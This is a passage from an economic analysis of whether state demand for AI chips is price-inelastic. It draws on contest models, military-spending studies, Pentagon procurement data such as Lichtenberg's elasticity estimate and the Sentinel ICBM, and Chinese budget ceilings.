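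Kirkegaard also found a weakness in the standard result, which assumes that each side knows exactly what winning is worth to the other. That is hard to believe of two governments. In Kirkegaard's own model, each contestant knows its own valuation but only the range of its rival's. Applied to compute, this model implies an elasticity below 1 when prices are equal. If every valuation from zero up to a common maximum is equally likely, B's elasticity is 0.83 at equal prices and passes 1 only when B pays 41% more than A. A slightly higher price no longer determines who is likely to buy more, so B has good reason to stay in the race.

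| Model | Elasticity at equal prices | B's compute at 1.2 times A's price | B's compute at 5 times A's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tullock contest | 1.00 | 83 | 11 |
| Tullock contest with diminishing returns (exponent 0.5) | 1.00 | 83 | 17 |
| All-pay auction, valuations known | 2.00 (for price rises) | 69 | 4 |
| All-pay auction, valuations private | 0.83 | 85 | 14 |

*B's compute is an index, with its level at equal prices set to 100 in each model. Valuations are equal except in the last row, where both countries draw them from the same range.*

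Private valuations give some support to the inelasticity claim when price differences are as small as the B30A's 20% penalty or the 25% fee on the H200. At five times the price, B loses more than 80% of its compute in all four versions.

### Demand for a minimum quantity

Rivalry produces steep demand when a state has threshold demand, meaning it needs a particular quantity and gets little value from anything less. The threshold could be relative, such as half of a rival's compute, or absolute, such as enough chips for one frontier training run.

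Suppose a state needs half as many chips as its rival, which has a million, and will spend at most $60 billion. At $30,000 a chip, it buys 500,000 for $15 billion. It would buy the same number at any price up to $120,000, so its price elasticity of demand is zero over that range. Above $120,000, it cannot afford 500,000 chips and must settle for fewer or abandon the goal.

A relative threshold also makes the buyer vulnerable to its rival's purchases. If the rival expands to two million chips, the state needs a million and can afford at most $60,000 a chip instead of $120,000. Two states can set thresholds that cannot both be met, as when the United States insists on twice China's compute and China insists on at least 60% of America's. Both then keep buying until one runs out of money, and higher chip prices make that happen sooner for any state that has to pay them.

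CSIS makes the fullest case for an absolute threshold, arguing that China needs only one laboratory able to match the American leaders. It compares this to nuclear deterrence, where a country can be secure without matching its opponent's arsenal. CSIS estimated that the largest American training runs at the time used about 100,000 chips. It expected American clusters to grow to between 300,000 and 500,000 chips, and a single frontier model to require millions by 2030.

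At $30,000 each, 100,000 chips cost $3 billion and a million cost $30 billion. A state prepared to spend $30 billion could pay up to ten times the normal price for the smaller cluster, but no more than the normal price for the larger one. Demand for a minimum number of chips that looks almost unaffected by price today could become highly sensitive to it as that minimum rises. This fits CSIS's view that China can assemble enough chips from mixed sources for now, but that the approach will fail once the minimum reaches millions of chips.

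Beijing might also reach the threshold without buying any chips. A 100,000-chip cluster would take only about 2% of the AI chips that CSIS expected China to have at the end of 2025. CSIS also expects the government to concentrate the country's resources, and it points to a national network launched in 2022 to pool computing power as a grid pools electricity. As long as the threshold is a small share of the existing stock, the price of new chips hardly affects whether China can meet it. However, moving existing chips to the cluster would take them away from their current users.

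The weakest part of the threshold argument is the assumption that falling slightly short is nearly as bad as having nothing. Under the power law in Jensen and colleagues' model, slightly less compute gives only slightly lower performance. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models competing laboratories. In its scenario, progress from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field takes 18 months at full speed. Halving the share of compute devoted to research lengthens this to only about 22 months, partly because Gan assumes that doubling research speed takes four times the compute and partly because the laboratory's total compute keeps growing. These are assumptions, not measurements, but under them a shortfall in compute means a delay. A state should pay heavily to avoid a four-month delay only if a rival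 could do something irreversible in that time.

### Whether a lead in AI would be decisive

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a country that controlled superintelligence could gain a "strategic monopoly" on power. The paper suggests that superintelligence would speed up all military innovation at once. Superintelligence might reveal the locations of nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make possible a missile defence that removes an opponent's ability to retaliate. States have no higher authority to protect them, so each tries to preserve its power relative to the others.

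*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) takes the possibility of a decisive advantage seriously but also reports several reasons to doubt it. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear arsenals even against superintelligence. New weapons would still have to be procured and produced, which would give a rival time to respond. Other analysts think espionage could make any lead short-lived.

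If a laggard can steal or copy the leader's model soon after its release, being first is worth less and the laggard needs less compute to develop its own model. In the Tullock contest, a smaller gap between winning and losing reduces both countries' compute purchases but doesn't change the elasticity of their demand. Copying also gives the laggard a substitute for training compute, which should make its demand for new chips more elastic. It would still need chips to run the copied model on a large scale.

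Only part of Hendrycks and colleagues' argument implies threshold demand. They also expect AI chips to become a basis of economic power, because each chip can run AI systems that do the work of people. On that view, each additional chip is useful, and a state doesn't need to buy some minimum number to benefit. They also think a state could respond to a rival's bid for dominance by sabotaging its data centres. If sabotage worked, it would be a substitute for keeping pace, and a state facing very high chip prices would have more reason to use it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that sabotage is a good substitute, because cyberattacks might not be enough and physical strikes on a nuclear-armed country could start a war.

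Even if a lead would be decisive, demand need not be vertical. When the quantity needed to win is unknown, the race becomes the all-pay auction, where the country that faces higher chip prices has the more elastic demand. Demand is vertical only if the state believes that a particular quantity will be enough and can afford it. A state trying to prevent a rival's monopoly could have such a quantity in mind if a modest amount of compute were enough for defence. But a state trying to win has no fixed target, because the amount it needs depends on what its rival buys.

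The most plausible combination is a minimum number of chips needed to stay near the frontier, with ordinary competition for any beyond it. Suppose a state wants 500,000 chips at normal prices and regards 100,000 as essential because they make up its most important cluster. If it pays five times as much per chip as its rival, it still buys the essential 100,000 but cuts the other 400,000 to about 44,000, as in the Tullock contest. Its total purchases fall by 71%. It is uncertain whether Beijing reasons this way. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

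### Spillovers, repeated purchases and the risk of disaster

These models treat compute as useful only to its buyer, but research in one country often helps its rivals. In Gan's model, laboratories that immediately publish everything they learn have no reason to race, because none of them can get ahead. Real publication is slower and less complete, so it would weaken the incentive to race without removing it. Spillovers can also change who benefits from a contest. Betto and Thomas show in *Asymmetric all-pay auctions with spillovers* that when the rivals' efforts affect the value of the prize, a contestant with higher costs and a lower valuation sometimes gets the larger payoff. The weaker side may therefore give up less reliably than in the basic auction model.

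Real rivals also buy chips repeatedly. A chip bought this year still works next year, so a state that expects tighter controls may stockpile even at a high price, while one that expects better domestic chips may wait. Repeated buying also lets governments respond to each other's restraint, which they can't do in a single round of purchases. The effect on elasticity is unpredictable because it depends on what each government expects.

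Fear of catastrophe gives both sides a reason to buy less compute. In Jensen and colleagues' model, an AI disaster hurts every player, and each player divides its compute between performance and safety. Raising compute prices for everyone reduces the risk of disaster only if safety becomes sufficiently harder to achieve as performance grows. Otherwise, when players buy less compute, the loss of safety adds more risk than the slower progress removes.

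Gan shows how competition can override this fear. In one scenario, three laboratories race even though full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would slow them enough to cut that chance to about 4%. The laboratories race because each gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger it creates. The model takes the growth of compute as given and contains no chip price, so it can help explain why rivals might accept risk but not how many chips they would buy.

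If each country in the Tullock contest expects every unit of compute to cause it harm equal to the unit's purchase price, the full cost of a unit is twice its price. A 1% price rise then increases the full cost by only 0.5%, and the elasticity at equal prices falls from 1 to 0.5. A cautious state would buy less compute than a reckless one but would also respond less to price. Inelastic demand can therefore come from fear of the technology as well as from eagerness to win.

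### Evidence from military spending

Decades of data on military budgets offer a partial test of whether states match their rivals. Most research on this question starts from a model by Lewis Fry Richardson that doesn't include price. In the model, a country's arms grow faster when its rival has more arms or its own grievances are greater, and more slowly as its existing arms become a burden.

Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith (2009), in *Determining Military Expenditures*, looked for this pattern in military spending as a share of GDP across 136 countries between 1988 and 2003. They used fixed-effects regressions, which compare each country with itself over time and so remove permanent differences between countries. They measured spending by hostile countries separately from spending by a wider "security web" of neighbours and regional powers, and they controlled for war, democracy, income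 and population.

Across the 103 countries analysed with the wider measure, a 10% increase in spending by a country's security web went with an increase of about 1.2% in its own military share of GDP, for example from 2% to about 2.02%. The additional effect of hostile countries was close to zero and statistically insignificant. An earlier study by Dunne and Perlo-Freeman, which used a different dataset, found a strong response to potential enemies.

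Countries' responses to their rivals vary widely around the average. When Dunne and colleagues let the response differ by country, 8 of 35 countries significantly raised their military share as their rivals spent more, 5 significantly lowered it, and 22, including China, showed no clear response. Pakistan was among those that lowered it, even though its rivalry with India is one of the few in which researchers have consistently found an arms race. Each country's estimate is weak because it rests on at most 16 years of data. The stronger result for neighbours could also reflect a shared threat, such as a regional war, that raised all their spending at once.

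Evidence from China's region also gives little support to a simple race. *Asia-Pacific Demand for Military Expenditure* (2018) covers 19 countries from 1991 to 2015. China's military spending grew more than ninefold in real terms, yet both American allies and other countries tended to spend less as China spent more. The study interprets this as free riding, or relying on others for protection. Countries outside the American alliances did respond to Chinese spending as a threat after 2002, and China spent more when those countries did. But China's military budget grew slightly more slowly than its economy, at 9.75% a year against 9.98%, so rising income could account for most of the increase.

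If a state buys more when its rivals do, that does not show that its demand is price-inelastic, because a rival's purchases shift the state's whole demand curve. *Asia-Pacific Demand for Military Expenditure* includes the price of defence relative to civilian goods in its theory, but researchers usually omit it from their estimates because they lack the data. The omission does not matter if military and civilian prices rise at the same rate. The paper cites evidence that they once did, and a later finding that Canadian military prices rose faster.

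Davies, Bangert and Watson (2015), in *Defence Equipment Cost Inflation in Europe*, a study for the European Defence Agency, describe weapons as "tournament" goods, which a buyer judges against what an opponent has. A ten-year-old car still gets its owner to work after a neighbour buys a faster one, but a fighter aircraft loses much of its value when an enemy acquires one that can reliably shoot it down. Militaries therefore keep paying for better performance. Davies and colleagues report that, for most types of equipment, improvements in performance account for all of the growth in cost.

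A buyer can have price-inelastic demand for performance and still buy fewer units. The British navy got an advanced ship in the Type 45 destroyer, but Britain built only six of the twelve it had originally planned.

AI models resemble tournament goods when they compete directly, for example when one country's model searches for weaknesses in software that another country's model defends. Chips resemble tournament goods less, because two B30As would supply roughly the computing power of one B300, whereas two obsolete fighters may be no match for a modern one. A state that insists on having a model as good as its rival's can still choose among chips by price, or train one strong model and run fewer copies of it.

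## How US weapons purchases respond to rising cost

Most research on arms races leaves out price, but the Pentagon's records of individual weapons programmes include it. A large programme lasts for years, and its expected cost changes as engineers learn what is needed to build the weapon. The Pentagon can respond by changing how many it plans to buy. Lichtenberg (1989), in *How Elastic is the Government's Demand for Weapons?*, compared changes in cost and quantity across 84 major weapons systems and estimated a price elasticity of demand of 0.55. This appears to be the most direct estimate of how a state's demand for weapons responds to price. If the estimate is right, the Pentagon spends more on a weapon when its price rises but buys noticeably fewer.

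### Lichtenberg's estimate

The figures come from Selected Acquisition Reports, which the Pentagon sends to Congress about its largest programmes. Each report compares the current plan with an earlier baseline and sorts cost changes by cause. Lichtenberg used the summary tables for the end of 1987.

The causes of cost changes matter because a programme's total cost also rises when the Pentagon orders more units. Lichtenberg therefore excluded changes that came from quantity, along with engineering changes, which pay for a different or better weapon, and support changes, which pay for extras such as spare parts. The remaining changes came from new schedules, revised cost estimates and a small residual category.

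In Lichtenberg's model, the Pentagon keeps buying a weapon until one more unit is worth no more than it costs. The value of an extra unit falls as the order grows because the Pentagon meets its most pressing needs first. The cost of an extra unit also falls, because manufacturers improve with practice. If Q is the number of units, then:

ln(value of one more unit) = constant − β ln Q

ln(cost of one more unit) = constant − α ln Q

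The price elasticity of demand is 1/β, so an elasticity of 0.55 means β is about 1.8. When the Pentagon buys 1% fewer units, the last unit it buys is therefore worth about 1.8% more.

Suppose the Pentagon plans to buy 1,000 missiles at $1 million each and the price doubles. With an elasticity of 0.55, it buys about 683 missiles (1,000 × 2^(−0.55)). The order shrinks by 32%, but total spending rises by 37%, from $1 billion to $1.37 billion.

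This example assumes a fixed price of $2 million, but a smaller order makes each missile more expensive because the manufacturer gets less practice. In the median programme, α was 0.284, so a 1% smaller order raised the cost of an extra unit by about 0.28%. If costs rise by 1% for some outside reason, the Pentagon first cuts its order by 0.55%. That cut raises costs by another 0.16%, which leads to a further cut of 0.09%, and so on. The total cut is 1/(β − α), or about 0.65%.

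In the missile example, doubling the underlying cost then leads the Pentagon to buy about 636 missiles at $2.27 million each, and the bill rises by 45%. Lichtenberg's pooled estimate of α, which gives more weight to programmes with large changes in quantity, is higher, at 0.449, and would raise the response from 0.65 to 0.73.

### How reliable the estimate is

The estimate depends heavily on which programmes and which costs Lichtenberg compared.

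| Comparison | Elasticity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All 84 programmes, ignoring start year | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| All 84 programmes, compared with others of the same start year | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| The 64 programmes whose planned quantity changed, same start year | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Costs of schedule changes only | 1.22 | 0.23 |
| Revised cost estimates only | 0.33 | 0.32 |

*The true value usually lies within about two standard errors of an estimate.*

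Lichtenberg's elasticity is statistically distinguishable from zero only when he accounts for the year each programme began. That adjustment is sensible, because older programmes had had more time to run over budget and had also gained more from the defence build-up of the early 1980s, when the Pentagon wanted more of almost everything. Planned quantities rose by an average of 26% across the sample. Rising demand therefore hid some of the effect of rising cost, and comparing programmes that began in the same year removes much of this distortion.

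The adjusted estimate is still imprecise. Its standard error implies a range of about 0.10 to 0.99. Lichtenberg also found signs that the standard errors could be up to 16% too small, and a full 16% correction widens the range to about 0.02 to 1.08. The data therefore make perfectly inelastic demand unlikely but only narrowly favour inelastic over unit-elastic demand.

A bigger problem is that purchases responded differently to different types of cost increase. A revised estimate is the closest thing in the data to a simple price rise, because the Pentagon has learned that the same weapon will cost more. Purchases responded only weakly to these revisions, and the effect was not statistically significant. Nearly all of the measured response was to cost increases from schedule changes, which may reduce quantity for reasons other than price. For example, a long delay can reveal serious technical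 problems that make the weapon less attractive at any price.

Delays can also result from a decision to buy less. If a threat fades, the Pentagon may cut the order and spread the remaining purchases over more years, which raises schedule-related costs. Cost would then rise as quantity fell, even though the higher cost did not cause the cut. Lichtenberg raised this objection and gave three replies:

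- Defence officials said they did not usually stretch out a programme because they had changed its final size. Stretching it out could even be a way to preserve the full order.
- Speeding a programme up also costs money, so weapons that had become more urgent should show rising costs and rising quantities. They would offset some of the programmes that had become less urgent.
- Lichtenberg used revised estimates and other cost changes to predict schedule-related costs, and then measured how quantity responded to the predicted part. The elasticity was 1.32, close to the original 1.22.

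The statistical check is less convincing than it looks because it assumes that a revised estimate affects quantity only through the schedule. A revised estimate also gives buyers new information about price, which could affect quantity directly. There is also evidence that budget cuts change quantity and schedule together. Williamson (2014), in *A Systems Estimation Approach to Cost, Schedule, and Quantity Outcomes*, describes how programme managers recalculate how many units they can afford and push spending into later years when Congress cuts their funding. If budget cuts or fading threats explain much of the schedule result, the true elasticity could be closer to the 0.33 for revised estimates.

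Missing programmes could bias the result in the opposite direction. The 1987 tables covered 100 systems, but Lichtenberg had to leave out 16. Thirteen had classified quantities. The Pentagon had cut two others to zero and the Air Force's small intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) from 645 to 3. If high costs led to those three cuts, omitting the programmes makes demand look less elastic than it was. Omitting the classified programmes could have biased the estimate in either direction.

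Lichtenberg's sample also contains few large price changes. Costs rose by about 5% on average, and the largest increase was about 2.6-fold. The estimate is therefore more informative about a 20% price rise than about a sixfold one.

### Cost, time and performance

Older data help explain why schedule changes might matter more to the Pentagon than cost estimates. The economists Merton Peck and Frederic Scherer studied 12 weapon systems for their 1962 book, *The Weapons Acquisition Process*. According to Lichtenberg, they found that actual costs averaged 3.2 times the original estimates, while development took 1.36 times as long as planned. Performance exceeded what was promised more often than it fell short.

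These figures suggest that officials cared most about performance, then about time, and least about cost. They would pay a lot to keep a weapon close to its schedule, so a programme that was still late probably had unusually serious problems. This fits Lichtenberg's finding that quantity responded most to schedule-related costs.

But Peck and Scherer thought that delays came mainly from a lack of urgency in low-priority programmes. That supports the objection to Lichtenberg's result, since low-priority programmes are also obvious candidates for smaller orders. The cost overruns do not give an elasticity either, because the ratio of 3.2 does not show whether a government paying three times as much for each aircraft buys the planned number or a third as many.

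### Later studies

Later research on the same kind of records has not confirmed Lichtenberg's estimate. Williamson had complete data for 67 of 244 programmes, covering 1965 to 1994. Purchases tended to be higher relative to plan in programmes whose costs had grown more, after adjustment for inflation and quantity. The correlation was 0.32, but if nothing else changed, it should be negative whether demand is elastic or inelastic.

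Something other than cost probably did change, since a successful weapon may attract both larger orders and expensive upgrades. Lichtenberg removed the cost of engineering changes, but Williamson's measure does not adjust for quality improvements. Williamson also reports a simple correlation, without comparing programmes that started in the same year. Some of the quantities include exports. For example, the Pentagon expected to buy 650 F-16 fighters, and production eventually reached 2,201 with foreign sales.

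Williamson found no correlation between delays and quantity. This is a more serious problem for Lichtenberg's estimate of 0.55, which depends on schedule changes. But Williamson measured months of delay, while Lichtenberg measured the cost of changing the schedule, which can rise even when a programme speeds up.

Other analysts have had too little data to estimate demand. MCR's *Economic Elasticity of Tactical Missile Costs* (2011), a conference presentation from a consulting firm, assumed that the government would buy fewer missiles if costs exceeded the budget. But MCR could not link changes in unit cost to the total number of missiles demanded using the available data, so it measured quantity by the size of each production lot.

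### How the Pentagon decides whether to continue

The Nunn–McCurdy Act of 1982 requires the Pentagon to reconsider a weapon when its cost rises far enough. The Pentagon must notify Congress of a "significant" breach when unit cost rises 15% above the current baseline or 30% above the original one. A breach is "critical" at 25% above the current baseline or 50% above the original, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025).

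After a critical breach, the Pentagon must investigate the cause and estimate the cost again. Since 2009 it has also had to cancel the programme unless it certifies that:

- the programme is essential to national security;
- no cheaper alternative would provide acceptable capability;
- the new cost estimate is reasonable;
- the programme has a higher priority than those that will lose money to pay for it;
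- its managers can control the cost.

If the programme survives, the Pentagon must restructure it and withdraw its most recent approval. The programme then has to win that approval again.

The tests for importance, alternatives and priority closely match three premises of the inelasticity claim. However, the Pentagon judges its own programmes and rarely fails them. GAO's *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011) reports 74 breaches, 39 of them critical, in 47 programmes between 1997 and 2009. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found only two programmes that the Pentagon had declined to certify. The Pentagon cancelled at least five others after a breach, but GAO could not tell whether the breach was the reason. In a later count of breaches from 2007 to 2016, cited in POGO's *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight*,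 the process ended four of 37 programmes.

Quantity can respond to price even when few programmes are cancelled, because the Pentagon can certify a programme as essential and still order half as many units. A smaller order can also cause the breach, since it spreads the cost of development over fewer units. The Congressional Research Service identifies decisions to buy fewer units as a direct cause of some breaches between 2012 and 2021. Comparing unit costs with quantities without accounting for this effect would exaggerate the elasticity of demand.

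### The Sentinel missile

The US government kept the planned number of Sentinel missiles fixed while their expected cost rose sharply. Sentinel is a new ICBM, due to replace the Minuteman III missiles that the United States has kept in silos since 1970. In January 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the Air Force told Congress that the expected cost per missile had risen from $118 million to at least $162 million in 2020 dollars, an increase large enough to count as a critical breach.

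By July the estimated cost of the whole programme had reached $140.9 billion, 81% more than in 2020, according to DoD News' *Department of Defense announces results of Sentinel Nunn-McCurdy Review*. William LaPlante, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, certified that Sentinel was essential and that no cheaper alternative would do. He also withdrew the programme's approval to enter full development, as the law requires.

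The Air Force still plans to buy 634 missiles, plus 25 for development and testing. Taken at face value, an 81% cost increase with no change in quantity implies an elasticity of zero. Congress has made this a case of threshold demand. Since its defence act for fiscal 2017, it has required at least 400 ICBMs on alert. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress already knew about the cost increase when it reaffirmed that minimum in the fiscal 2026 act and required at least 450 silos.

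Officials blame the overrun on silos, command centres and other infrastructure, not the missile itself, according to *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (Hadley, 2026). Ordering 50 fewer missiles would therefore recover little of the extra money unless the Air Force also gave up silos. Demand depends on the cost of one more unit, which for the missiles alone may have risen much less than 81%.

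The Pentagon also saved money without reducing the number of missiles. The original design would have cost $160 billion, and simpler launch facilities helped lower the estimate to $141 billion (Liang, *Overbudget ICBM Program Survives Review*, 2024). The Pentagon accepted a delay of several years as well. The Air Force may have to keep Minuteman III in service until 2050, 14 years longer than planned (GAO, *National Security Snapshot*, 2026).

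Whether Sentinel had an alternative depends on what the government required of it. Liang reports that the Pentagon considered "four or five" options in its review, including keeping Minuteman III until 2070 and putting missiles on road vehicles, and rejected them all as inadequate or more expensive. It did not consider shorter extensions of Minuteman III, which two members of Congress had asked it to price. One of them, John Garamendi, also objected that the Pentagon never examined whether the country needed so many land-based missiles. A government that treats 400 missiles as a fixed requirement rules out buying fewer, the cheapest response to a price rise.

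The Pentagon remained committed to Sentinel in 2026, though it did not know the new price. General Dale White, who oversees the programme, said in February that he foresaw no funding problems, and the head of US Strategic Command called Sentinel essential, according to Defense One's *Cost estimate for new Sentinel ICBM plan won’t arrive until year’s end* (2026). The Air Force hoped to regain approval for full development by the end of the year. The new cost figures were still not ready in September, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*. Hadley reports that in October the Air Force still planned to replace all 450 silos, now with entirely new ones, and was considering buying land for up to 120 of them.

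White also said the Pentagon was treating $141 billion as a cap, according to Breaking Defense's *Sentinel ICBM to clear key milestone this year, go operational ‘early 2030s’* (2026). If costs rise again, the government will have to exceed that cap, simplify the system further or lower the legal minimum. Most of the spending is still to come. The Air Force's $4.6 billion request for fiscal 2027 is mainly for research and testing, so Congress could still reduce the order when it has to pay for production.

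### The B-2 and the F-22

The B-2 stealth bomber and the F-22 fighter also became much more expensive, but the United States bought far fewer of them than it had planned. The Air Force wanted 132 B-2s and got 21. Early on, it planned to buy 750 F-22s, but production for the operational fleet stopped at 187. Williamson treats the F-22 as an example of a familiar pattern in American weapons buying, in which the order shrinks, the unit cost rises and the schedule slips.

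The Air Force had designed both aircraft to fight the Soviet Union. The Pentagon reduced the planned B-2 fleet to 75 in 1990, as the Cold War was ending. President George H. W. Bush limited it to 20 in January 1992, a month after the Soviet Union dissolved, and the Air Force later converted a test aircraft into the twenty-first. The planned F-22 fleet shrank several times during the 1990s and 2000s. When Defense Secretary Robert Gates moved to end production in 2009, American forces were fighting insurgents without air forces in Iraq and Afghanistan, and the Pentagon was preparing to buy large numbers of the newer F-35.

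Lichtenberg's estimate can be used to roughly separate the effect of cost from the effect of the changed threat. If quantity falls by 0.65% for each 1% rise in underlying cost, cost alone would have had to rise about 17-fold to reduce the B-2 order from 132 to 21, and more than eightfold to explain the F-22 reduction. Neither aircraft's underlying cost rose that much, so most of the reduction must have come from weaker demand, unless demand for these aircraft was much more elastic than for the average weapon. That is possible, because a government looking for cuts can save a lot by buying fewer expensive aircraft.

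Small orders are partly responsible for the high unit costs. Suppose an aircraft costs $20 billion to develop and $500 million to build. If the government buys 132, the average cost is about $650 million each. If it buys 21, the average is about $1.45 billion, even though each additional aircraft still costs $500 million to build. A government that compared these averages might wrongly conclude that a price rise had forced it to cut the order.

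By contrast, the threat Sentinel is meant to deter has grown. LaPlante justified the programme partly by pointing to competitors that were modernising their nuclear forces, and New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Cost rose sharply for all three weapons, but the government cut orders only for the two aircraft, whose original opponent had disappeared. Three cases cannot establish a rule, and Sentinel also has legal minimums that the aircraft lacked. Still, they suggest that a change in the perceived threat can easily outweigh a change in price. For compute, the equivalent would be a change in how decisive Beijing thinks AI will be.

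### Applying the evidence to chips

If China's strategic demand for chips had an elasticity of 0.55, a 20% rise in the price would cut its purchases by about 10%, and a 25% rise would cut them by about 12%. Lichtenberg's estimate is uncertain enough that the reduction from a 20% rise could be anywhere from 2% to 17%. At five times the normal price, the same elasticity would cut purchases by 59%, but no programme in the 1987 data had a price rise close to that.

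These figures need adjusting before anyone applies them to China's demand for chips, which differ from American weapons in several ways. Lichtenberg measured demand for specific weapons, and a government that finds one missile too expensive can often buy a different one. The closest equivalent is demand for a particular Nvidia chip, which should be more elastic than demand for compute as a whole.

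The extra response that raises the figure from 0.55 to 0.65 mostly does not apply to Nvidia. The Pentagon is often a weapon's main customer, so a smaller order makes each unit more expensive. Nvidia sells worldwide, and its costs would change little if a Chinese ministry bought fewer chips. The effect could matter for Huawei, which depends much more on Chinese buyers.

American weapons programmes also have political protection that imported chips lack. Williamson notes that Congress sometimes preserves a programme that the Pentagon wants to end. Weapons contracts support domestic companies and jobs, so a legislator may want the spending even when the weapon has become a poor bargain. This may explain part of the Pentagon's apparent indifference to price.

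Weapons purchases also differ from chip purchases in their sunk costs. By the time the Pentagon learns that a weapon will cost more, it has usually spent large sums on development that it cannot recover, so the cost of finishing the weapon may look acceptable. A state buying finished chips has made no comparable investment in the next shipment, although existing data centres and software written for Nvidia's platform have a similar but weaker effect.

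Chips are also easier to buy in smaller numbers than missile silos or bombers, so the nearest parallel among American weapons may be munitions, which the Pentagon orders in bulk. Williamson found that munitions programmes lost a much larger share of their planned quantity than other programmes, and suggested that the Pentagon cut them when they went over budget. Only about five of the 67 programmes were for munitions, so this is weak evidence that buyers who can easily take fewer units often do so when costs rise.

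Peck and Scherer's findings suggest that demand is less elastic when time is short. The officials they studied tolerated a tripling of cost more readily than a long delay. A state with the same priorities might pay a large premium for chips it could install this year, even if it expected cheaper domestic ones in three years.

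## Budget ceilings

A state that would gladly pay a large premium for chips still has to find the money. Its budget ceiling is the most it can or will spend on a purpose. Suppose it wants a quantity Q* and has a budget B. It can afford the full quantity at any price up to B/Q*. Above that price, it spends the whole budget and gets fewer chips:

quantity = Q*, if the price is at or below B/Q*

quantity = B ÷ price, if the price is above B/Q*

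The demand curve is therefore vertical up to a kink at a price of B/Q*. Elasticity jumps from 0 to 1 at that price, because a fixed budget buys 1% fewer chips when each chip costs 1% more.

Suppose Beijing wants one million B300s and will spend up to $100 billion on them. A server with eight B300s costs about $550,000 in the United States, according to *倒卖B300* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志). Beijing's demand curve kinks at $800,000 a server, because above that price the budget no longer covers all one million chips.

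| Price of an eight-chip server | Chips bought | Spending | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $550,000 (US price) | 1,000,000 | $69 billion | 0 |
| $690,000 (US price plus 25%) | 1,000,000 | $86 billion | 0 |
| $800,000 | 1,000,000 | $100 billion | kink |
| $1.6 million | 500,000 | $100 billion | 1 |
| $3 million | 267,000 | $100 billion | 1 |

A 25% fee would cost Beijing $17 billion without reducing the number of chips it buys. A price rise from $800,000 to $3 million would leave its spending unchanged but cut the number of chips it buys by nearly three-quarters.

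If a state already spends all it can on chips, its demand is unit-elastic however high the stakes. Higher stakes can even lower the kink, the price above which the budget limits how much the state buys. If Beijing decides that it needs two million chips but still has only $100 billion, the kink drops to $400,000 a server, which is below the US price. Any increase from the US price then reduces the number of chips Beijing can buy.

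Budget ceilings are rarely rigid, because a government can raise a budget when prices rise. If it adds φ% to the budget for every 1% rise in price, its elasticity above the kink is 1 − φ. The ceiling is rigid when φ is 0, and the government covers the whole price increase when φ is 1. Lichtenberg's estimate of 0.55 for American weapons is consistent with a φ of 0.45.

The ceiling probably covers the whole data centre, not just the servers. With IFP's cost shares, this lowers elasticity above the kink to 0.71 at US prices and to 0.93 at $3 million a server, where servers make up nearly the whole bill. Government agencies also reach their ceilings at different prices, so the state's overall demand curve bends gradually. If agencies that buy 40% of the chips have reached their ceilings and the others haven't, total elasticity is 0.4.

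### The bill for a million chips

A B300 server costs roughly $3 million in China at the markups Ferreira reported in November 2026. A million chips fill 125,000 servers, which would cost about $69 billion at the US price and $375 billion at the Chinese price.

| Chinese spending in 2026 | Amount | Share needed at US prices | Share needed at $3 million a server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced defence budget | 1.91 trillion yuan ($277 billion) | 25% | 135% |
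| Central government's own spending | 4.54 trillion yuan ($658 billion) | 10% | 57% |
| Central spending on science and technology | 426 billion yuan ($62 billion) | 111% | 607% |
| AI capital spending by large technology companies | 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) | 49% | 270% |

The government figures come from the budget report of China's Ministry of Finance (2026), converted at the exchange rate implied by Arab News' *China raises defense budget by 7 percent for 2026* (2026). They leave out the 10.4 trillion yuan that Beijing transfers to local governments. The company figure is a forecast from Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*.

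Both the defence and the company figures may be too low. A consultancy has concluded that China now spends more than the United States on military equipment, even though its announced defence budget is about a third the size of America's, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*. Rhodium's forecast covers 13 listed companies, according to *China’s tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026), so it may exclude the up to $70 billion that ByteDance, a private company, plans to spend. Other estimates are close to Rhodium's or lower. Moody's expects about $140 billion from leading Chinese technology companies, and Goldman Sachs expected $100 billion from Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu, according to Wallstreetcn's *AI大战*.

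The comparison also sets a one-off purchase against annual budgets. If the chips last four years, they cost about $17 billion a year at US prices, or 6% of the defence budget, and $94 billion a year at $3 million a server, or 34%. A state in a race might replace them sooner, which would raise the annual cost.

The $375 billion figure is only a guide to scale, because it applies a $3 million quote for one server to the 125,000 servers needed for a million chips. Nobody is offering that many at that price. 财经杂志 investigated a rumour that Shenzhen had 1,000 B300 servers in stock. Even if the rumour was true, those servers would hold only 8,000 chips, less than 1% of a million. One broker spent two months looking for stock without completing a sale. An order for 125,000 servers would push the price far above $3 million each or go unfilled, although a government with its own supplier might pay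 less than the brokers ask.

### Limits on what companies can spend

Companies buy most of China's frontier chips, and some may already be near their budget ceilings. If the $139 billion in Rhodium's forecast all went to B300 clusters, including networking and energy, it would buy about 1.4 million chips at US prices, or about 345,000 at $3 million a server.

Rhodium found that revenue from the companies' AI laboratories covers less than 8% of this year's spending. The rest has to come from other businesses, savings, lenders and shareholders. ByteDance can pay for much of its planned spending out of the roughly $50 billion of profit it made in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026).

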